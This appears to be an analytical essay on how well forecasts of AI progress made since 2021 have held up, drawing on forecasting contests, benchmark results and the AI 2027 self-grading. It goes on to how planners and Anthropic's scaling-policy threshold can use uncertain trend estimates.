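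Traders have much less financial incentive to correct prices when the event is far away. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 20 years if AGI exists by then, and a trader who thinks the chance is 50% could earn 5% a year elsewhere. An expected 50 cents in 20 years is worth about 19 cents today, so the trader will buy only if the contract costs less than 19 cents, and will bet against AGI only if it costs more than 81. Between those prices, the trader has no financial reason to bet, even if the price is far from their own estimate. Paying interest on the stakes would help, but people who think that money, or the market itself, might mean little after AGI would still have little reason to tie up their savings in a bet on it.

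Loose definitions also force traders to predict how the organisers will interpret the rules. With strict definitions, such as the lists of tests in Metaculus's questions on general AI, a system might be able to pass a test long before anyone arranges it. Incentives work best on narrow, short-term questions, such as a benchmark score at the end of the year, but good answers to those may reveal little about whose AGI date to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had forecast the year's progress about as well as people who expected it later.

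## How accurate have forecasts made since 2021 been?

Many shorter-range forecasts about AI have resolved since 2021, although nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050. The largest errors came from people who greatly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. Other forecasts were accurate, and some were too optimistic.

### The 2021 benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, and his research group set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks on 30 June 2022, and on the same date in the next three years. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, and forecasters gave a full probability distribution instead of a single number. These are the first year's results, from Steinhardt's *AI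 forecasting one year in* (2022):

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

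The MATH and MMLU results were both in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters did not expect a score above 50% on MATH until 2025. Even that much progress surprised Steinhardt, since the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. A model passed 50% three years earlier than forecast.

The size of the MATH error depended on when one model's result was published. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on the day the question resolved, and the previous best was about 7%. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The forecasters still underestimated how fast AI was improving, but with a yearly deadline, a small change in publication date can make the same forecast look accurate or badly wrong.

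Hypermind's software also limited how wide some distributions could be. Lifland, who took part, thought that a wider distribution might have covered the MMLU result but probably not the MATH one. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety used software without that limit and gave a roughly 75% chance that the best MATH score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

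Forecasts made after Minerva were much better. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered predictions for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He judged that Metaculus had done about as well as he had and that Hypermind had done worst, with the MMLU result again far outside its range. That ranking is based on two questions. The best-informed people may also have stayed out. One participant avoided the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did.

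### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute scored them in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and these are the average probabilities that each group had given to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

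| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Some of the experts' lead over the superforecasters probably came from knowing about recent results. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for the MATH benchmark in 2024 at 55%, when Minerva had already reached 50.3% or was about to. Steinhardt suspects that the experts heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters raised their estimates later in the tournament, but the estimates were still too low.

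Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The experts did better on AI but had no clear advantage overall, partly because they did worse on climate technology. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. In both fields they expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate only on AI, where progress was fast.

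Participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules. Assuming no change would have predicted benchmark scores very badly, so this result is a poor guide to forecasting AI. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual, but even the median did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

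### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the following year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses:

| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
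| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but the forecasters were unusual. AI Digest recruited them mostly through its newsletter and X, and half expected HLMI by 2030, about 17 years before the median in the survey of AI authors. Some also had a better starting point than the table suggests. OpenAI's o3 had just raised the best scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, and AI Digest added these scores to the survey after it had opened.

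Among the benchmarks, respondents' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, so their forecasts reflected what they thought companies would disclose as well as what AI could do. OpenAI also raised its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which respondents had given only a 30% chance.

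Even these respondents greatly underestimated revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date (the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion), but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed growth of two to three times a year, and tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold. The same people expected public concern about AI to rise much more than it did, so they were not too cautious about everything.

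### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, AI 2027, by estimating a *pace* for each measure. A pace of 1 means the world is on the scenario's schedule, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, its valuation reached $500 billion that June, but it actually did so in about October, taking six months instead of two, which is a pace of about a third. The scenario also had scores on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%, so the actual gain was about a fifth of the predicted one. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule.

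In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo combined these measures into an overall pace of about 65%. The team had said from the start that slower progress was more likely, so this was not a great failure. But the figure depends heavily on how one combines the measures. The team averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. These are higher mainly because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which had mostly grown on schedule. The team thought compute deserved less weight than capability, which is reasonable, but an equally reasonable choice would have raised the figure by almost 20 points.

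The team's original graph of time horizons contained an error, so the team also had to decide which prediction to grade. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as in the published graph and 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the underlying model.

The team later decided that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. Its new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its old one for the beginning, so the measured progress was almost zero, although the team believed that AI had become considerably more helpful. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project admitted that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

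In August Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again, found that progress was running at 70% to 90% of its pace, and used 75%. The earlier figure was 65%, but the team had since dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had gone badly, and the late-2025 compute predictions, most of which had gone well. The increase therefore does not show that the world was catching up with the scenario.

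The worst miss in August was on public awareness of AI, which had not risen in the survey the team had chosen to track. The team wondered whether it had picked a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. A reader replied that people who work on AI mostly notice others who care about it, so the team should trust the survey over its own impressions. An outside grader would have had less reason to doubt the measure.

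Even honest self-grading can be unreliable. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual industry review, also grades its own predictions and publishes a reason for every verdict. It counted two hits, five partial successes and three misses among its ten predictions from 2025, a success rate of 20%, or 45% if partial successes earn half credit. The AI Futures Project published its predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so readers can apply different weights.

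Newer evidence about AI 2027 is mixed. Progress at the scenario's speed would bring the 80% time horizon to about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR's November results suggest that even the 50% horizon was only about one working week, so AI is behind the scenario on that measure. In the scenario, AI also speeds up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. In November the team estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress as a whole, a similar measure, by a factor of 1.7. That is much closer to schedule than the earlier grades suggested.

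### Two tests of the expert panel

In the panel survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated the 80% time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

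For the horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to the typical expert's forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December, it would have had to double about every seven months. That was the average rate between 2019 and 2025, but METR had reported in January that the doubling time since 2023 was only 131 days. At that rate, the horizon would reach nearly six hours by the end of the year. The typical forecast therefore matched the older, slower trend, whether or not the experts worked it out that way.

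Cotra made a similar error and then may have overcorrected. In January 2026 she predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she wrote that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had made this forecast seem much too low within weeks, and that she now expected more than 100 hours. If the November figure of about 40 hours is right, her January forecast was too low, but closer than her revised one. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.

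The panel's other test concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Only one had been solved by 2025. In August and September of that year, the panel forecast when AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Experts disagreed widely about 2040. The middle half gave between 30% and 81%, while the most confident tenth gave around 95% and the least confident tenth around 10%.

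About a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which presents an AI system's proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof was 17 million lines long and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs.

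The words "substantially assist" mean that Alpöge's part in the work does not matter. Some panellists had given low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, but the panel's question was about solving a problem, not receiving the prize money. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is much stricter. It requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so neither proof would count until a journal published it. The 17 people who answered gave a median date of December 2035.

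The proofs are evidence against some of the reasons that experts gave, but they do not by themselves show that the median expert was badly calibrated. Several pessimists had argued that language models could not do such creative work and AI would need an entirely new design, yet Claude is a language model. People with inside knowledge were surprised too. OpenAI set its new model to work on all six open problems on 1 September, and one of its researchers, Noam Brown, said "We didn't expect it to solve any," according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

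### Do the errors lean one way?

Forecasters have more often been too low than too high about capability, but the errors were not all in one direction:

| | Too low | About right | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | MATH and MMLU in 2022; Olympiad gold; Cybench | RE-Bench and FrontierMath in 2025 | Image robustness in 2022; SWE-bench Verified in 2025 |
| Deployment | AI companies' revenue in 2025 | OpenAI's revenue in AI 2027 | |
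| Transformation | | | Public concern in 2025 |

An earlier Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. There is little evidence about deployment, and public concern is at best a weak sign of transformation. None of these contests scored a forecast of AI's effect on productivity or employment.

The type of question also affects which errors can appear. The State of AI Report mostly predicts that striking events will happen within a year, so when it is wrong, it has usually predicted them too early. In 2023, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within twelve months, but this took longer. Looking only at that record would suggest that forecasters expect too much.

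The capability errors also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they can share a cause. Better reasoning in language models, for example, helped with all four of the tournament's AI results. If the four had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all would happen (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023), and the experts' would imply about 1 in 500. The results would then favour the experts' view by 65 to 1. But if one cause made them all happen together, the chance of all four could be as high as that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. In that case, the results would favour the experts' view by less than 4 to 1.

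A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasts to which a set of related ones is equivalent. If there are n forecasts and each pair of errors has correlation r, the number is

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Four benchmark forecasts with a correlation of 0.7 provide only as much evidence as 1.3 independent forecasts, and a hundred would provide only as much as 1.4. Nobody has measured the correlation for these contests, but Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey tend to rise together.

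Errors in different contests can also come from the same surprise. Minerva, for example, surprised both the forecasters on Hypermind and the superforecasters in the first stage of their tournament. On a generous count, the errors described here come from about three surprises: the language models of 2022, the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, and the faster progress of 2026. If forecasters were equally likely to err in either direction, all three would be underestimates one time in eight. This gives some reason to suspect a lasting bias towards underestimating progress, but there is too little evidence to measure it. The accurate benchmark forecasts for 2025 suggest that forecasters can correct it.

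### Does short-range skill carry over?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions in the 2022 tournament with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. If the people who forecast best over one year had also agreed about the long term, their long-term view would deserve extra weight.

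A weak relationship could still exist, because 38 questions are a noisy test of skill. Suppose skilled forecasters do tend towards one view about 2100, with a correlation of 0.4, but only a tenth of the variation in measured accuracy reflects lasting skill. The observed correlation would then be about 0.13, too small to detect reliably with 169 people. So the tournament gives no reason to prefer either side's long-range views, but it does not prove that skill is irrelevant to them.

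The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

### How well do AI systems forecast?

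AI systems can also make forecasts, but the main difficulty in testing them is that a language model may have read about the outcome of any past event. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about the future. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 Metaculus questions. The models appeared to get better Brier scores than the crowd of human users but did significantly worse than expert forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (Metaculus, 2026), which combined Metaculus's own studies with outside research, similarly concluded that AI systems beat the public, compete with active forecasters and trail the best professionals.

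By July 2026, the best AI systems were only slightly behind top human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that the best systems, with added software to guide their research, would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale, compared with 36 for top professionals. If AI systems kept gaining 0.9 points a month, they would catch up around the end of the year. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, humans came first and second and an AI system came third. Luck plays a large part in such a short contest. Only two of the ten leading humans from the spring were in the top ten partway through the summer contest.

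Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) warns against reading too much into an AI win on that benchmark. Many of its questions concern weather, sport and finance, where AI benefits from plentiful data. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, and developers enter so many AI systems that one may eventually beat those scores by luck. Good Judgment has a stake in this comparison because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but the benchmark does have these weaknesses. In early 2026 the best AI system's error on questions taken from prediction markets was still almost 50% larger than the superforecasters'.

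Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not forecast geopolitical events much better than trained people, because they think people are already close to the limit that chance places on accuracy. Their view will look right if AI systems match the best human forecasters and then stop improving. Another year or two of forecasting contests should be enough to show whether this happens.

Long-range forecasts are harder to check. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasting systems for the probability that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. This agreement shows that AI can quickly produce an answer similar to a superforecaster's, but not that the answer is accurate. An AI system that imitates superforecasters might also copy their tendency to underestimate AI.

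The most relevant large test covers scientific advances. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 published results into forecasting questions for six models. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when choosing which of four methods had produced an advance. But when it predicted whether a stated advance would happen, it was right only 49% of the time, worse than the 57% it would have got by always answering no. Its predicted dates were on average 9.5 months too late.

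The test's design partly explains the error in dates. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, and the test included only advances published by March 2026. The test therefore counted any predicted date after March 2026 as late, and it left out advances that had not yet arrived, which GPT-5.4 might have dated too early. The poor yes-or-no results are more worrying because this selection does not explain them.

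There is much less evidence on how well AI systems forecast AI progress in particular. In March 2026 a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog posted ChatGPT 5.4 Pro's estimate that the world was moving at 70% of AI 2027's pace. This is between the team's figures for February and August, but the February figure was already online, so ChatGPT may have started from it.

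## How should forecasts of this quality be used?

Governments, companies and students have to make plans that depend on AI before forecasters agree. One response is to look for conclusions that different methods share. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. How much it strengthens the evidence depends on how independent the methods are.

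### Five forecasts from the same data

Suppose five people forecast the year of some milestone, and each is typically wrong by five years. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average forecast is typically wrong by 5/√5, or about 2.2 years.

Now suppose all five forecasters use the same chart of time horizons and the same estimates of training compute. Flaws in those data give everyone the same error, typically four years, and each person's own method adds a separate error of about three years. Each forecast is still typically wrong by five years, because 4² + 3² = 5². But averaging reduces only the separate errors, so the average of the five is typically wrong by √(4² + 3²/5), or about 4.2 years.

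| Number of forecasts | Typical error of the average, independent data | Typical error of the average, shared data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 2 | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 5 | 2.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 100 | 0.5 years | 4.0 years |

Two forecasts from separate data are therefore more useful than a hundred from the same data. Shared data also make forecasts look more trustworthy than they are. The five dependent forecasts agree with one another more closely than the five independent ones do, but their average is nearly twice as far from the truth.

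AI forecasts are closer to the dependent case, because many of them use measurements from METR and Epoch AI. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Their own review isn't fully independent either, because language models drafted most of it, partly from what they had learned in training, and the researchers then checked and revised the text.

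The agreement is still some evidence, because it reduces the chance that one badly built model caused the shift to earlier dates. But it is closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to three. A simple precaution is to average forecasts that share data before combining them with the rest. If three forecasts based on time horizons give 2029, 2030 and 2031, a survey gives 2047 and a historical comparison gives 2060, the average of all five is 2039. Counting the first three as one forecast gives 2046.

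### Forecasts that change what happens

Moore's law began as an observation about chips and became a target. The American semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its 1994 technology roadmap, which helped chipmakers, investors and governments plan research years ahead. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace. Social scientists use the term *reflexivity* for predictions that change the behaviour of the people they are about. The long success of Moore's law is therefore partly evidence of what an industry can do when it agrees on a schedule, and a trend without such a target may not last as long.

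The sociologist Harro van Lente described in the 1990s how promises about a technology turn into obligations. Researchers make a promise to attract funds, and once funders and rivals have accepted it, anyone who doesn't pursue it appears to be falling behind. AI investment fits this description. Sarma and colleagues put spending on AI infrastructure by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at over $300 billion a year, and note that companies may spend for fear of losing to a competitor, even if they haven't concluded that AGI is near. The biggest investors often publish the earliest dates for AGI, so someone who counts both the dates and the spending as evidence may be counting one belief twice.

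A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors, and urged AI companies to slow down (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). If companies did slow down, forecasts of early AGI might fail because people had believed them. Forecasters can deal with this by attaching a condition, such as "if no government restricts training". Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting the same event under several policies, because an official who hears that something has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether any available action would change that probability.

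Financial and political interests affect which forecasts the public hears. An early date helps companies raising money and campaigners who want urgent regulation, while a distant one helps companies that want regulators to leave them alone and critics with a reputation for scepticism. An organisation whose staff hold a range of views can distort the public record without lying, by publicising the views that suit it. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic predicted in a submission on US AI policy that powerful AI would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027.

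Interests can affect the measurements too. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote problems for it did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced o3's score. A forecaster who used that score was trusting OpenAI not to have used its access to raise it, though the access alone doesn't show that the score was wrong.

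### Which signals deserve trust?

Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of evidence that people use to judge where AI is heading:

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | High | Compute alone does not guarantee capability |
| Investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions differ and participants are unrepresentative |
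| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | New designs or training methods may break them |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move them a lot |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | No agreement on how fast AI will spread |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts dates. A "high" rating for compute means that analysts can observe chips and spending fairly well, which is useful for judging what companies will be able to train next year but does not give a date for AGI. The rating for forecasts moving earlier seems too generous, given how much data those forecasts share. Investment is also partly a response to forecasts, so two of the three highest-rated signals are not independent of each other.

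### Scenarios or probabilities?

Because specific dates are unreliable, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to treat forecasts as scenarios. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could prepare for early AGI in the same way. Governments would also choose *reassessment triggers*, observable events that prompt them to revise the plan. Two suggested triggers are AI independently completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI doing more than half of AI research.

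The opposing view is that planners can't set priorities without probabilities. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider made this argument in 2001, after the UN's climate panel published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions without saying how likely each was. He warned that readers would supply their own probabilities, and many later studies did treat a very high emissions scenario as "business as usual". The panel's scenario developers replied to Schneider that emissions depend on human choices, which don't have probabilities in the way physical measurements do.

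Schneider had the better argument for anyone with a limited budget. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. One prevents $1 billion of damage if AGI arrives by 2030, and the other prevents $200 million of damage if it arrives later. The government can't choose between them using only a list of scenarios. The first programme is better if the chance of AGI by 2030 is above one in six, and a rough probability is often good enough to judge whether it is.

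### When the date matters and when it doesn't

Some decisions come out the same for almost any date. Imagine a government that can build an institute to test advanced AI. The institute costs $100 million to set up, takes two years to become useful, costs $20 million a year to run, and would prevent $2 billion of damage when advanced AI arrives. The same government could spend $1 billion on training people for work that advanced AI will eventually do. The training returns $150 million a year until then. If both start at the beginning of 2027, these are the net benefits, ignoring interest:

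| Advanced AI arrives at the start of | Testing institute | Training programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $1,840 million | −$550 million |
| 2035 | $1,740 million | $200 million |
| 2045 | $1,540 million | $1,700 million |
| 2060 | $1,240 million | $3,950 million |

The institute is worth building whichever date is right. Waiting five years would save about $100 million in running costs but risk $2 billion of damage if AI arrived before the delayed institute was ready. Waiting is therefore sensible only if the chance of AI arriving that early is below about 5%.

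The training programme is a good investment only if advanced AI arrives after about September 2033. If the only possible arrival dates were 2030 and 2045, the government should go ahead unless it thought 2030 was at least 76% likely. Two officials who put the chance of 2030 at 20% and 60% could therefore agree to go ahead despite their different forecasts.

The institute looks like a safe choice partly because of how much damage it is assumed to prevent. If it prevented only $400 million, it would lose money unless AI arrived before 2042. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe, while the harm from bad regulation, such as research that nobody starts, is hard to see. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive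 evidence can leave society exposed.

Triggers help only if there is enough time to respond after they occur. Suppose a legislature will act when AI can complete two-week software projects (80 hours), and wants new laws in place before AI can complete year-long projects (2,000 hours). The time horizon has to double 4.6 times between the two. That takes 33 months if it doubles every 7 months, but 17 months if it doubles every 3.6 months. A legislature that needs two years to pass the laws and bring them into force would be in time only at the slower rate.

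For this reason, Sarma and colleagues base different types of policy on different evidence. Security measures should respond to an AI system's capabilities before it goes on sale. Help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs are observed, if the government has already built the system for delivering it. They also warn against triggers for automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and none of these changed policy dramatically.

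### A rule that depends on a trend

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July) sets a threshold for automated AI research that can be crossed in two ways. The first is to build models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second, "dramatic acceleration", depends on a trend estimate. It applies if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

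Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Anthropic therefore needs a scale with equal units to apply the rule, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists. Effective compute provides a unit, but researchers have to estimate it from benchmark scores and experiments.

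The rule also needs a baseline, and Anthropic defines a "sustained" rate as one that lasted at least three generations of models. The threshold depends heavily on which period is chosen. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. If the earlier speed was 1, the later speed was 1.9. A company with that history would reach the threshold at a speed of 2 using the earlier baseline and 3.8 using the later one. The word "fastest" suggests the later baseline, which is the better choice for detecting acceleration caused by AI itself.

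A single model can distort estimates of the current rate of progress. Anthropic's index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year when Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend. A surplus of that size makes progress look 1.9 times as fast when measured over six months, but only 1.4 times as fast over a year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump into a 50% time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview. METR's November results suggest a horizon of about a working week for later models, roughly half as long. METR had changed its tasks by then, but the comparison is still a good reason to wait for results from several models before revising the estimated rate.

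Even a real acceleration may have a cause other than automation. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic had been behind on the index and may just have caught up. It may also have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which would bring forward gains that it couldn't keep repeating. Ruling out such explanations requires internal records of compute, staffing and experiments, which outsiders normally can't see.

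The rule is hard to apply because its threshold is a speed-up of 2, and nobody can measure progress precisely enough to tell 2 from 1.97. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is now 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty is roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 37% chance that the true figure is at least 2. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic described the speed-up in its public August report as "not yet by a factor of 2", but wrote in the private version that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

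Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July, and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, Anthropic will not count the threshold as crossed if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, for example by keeping progress at its old rate when it would otherwise have halved. That makes sense for a rule meant to detect runaway progress, but it also means that a company could depend on AI for much of its research without crossing the threshold.

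Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its earlier pledge to pause if capabilities far outstripped safety research. Anthropic now plans measures such as detailed logging of its AI development, stronger security research and outside review of its risk reports. It promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors. Once Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, outsiders must review the risk report if it is heavily redacted. The trust that helps oversee the company can ask for a review earlier.

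Anthropic could reasonably adopt these measures before it is sure that progress has doubled, because they would do much less harm than a halt if they proved unnecessary. If failing to act in time would do ten times as much harm as acting unnecessarily, Anthropic should act once the chance of having crossed the threshold exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. On the rough estimate of 37%, it should already have acted. A rule that stopped all development would therefore need a higher probability and better measurements.
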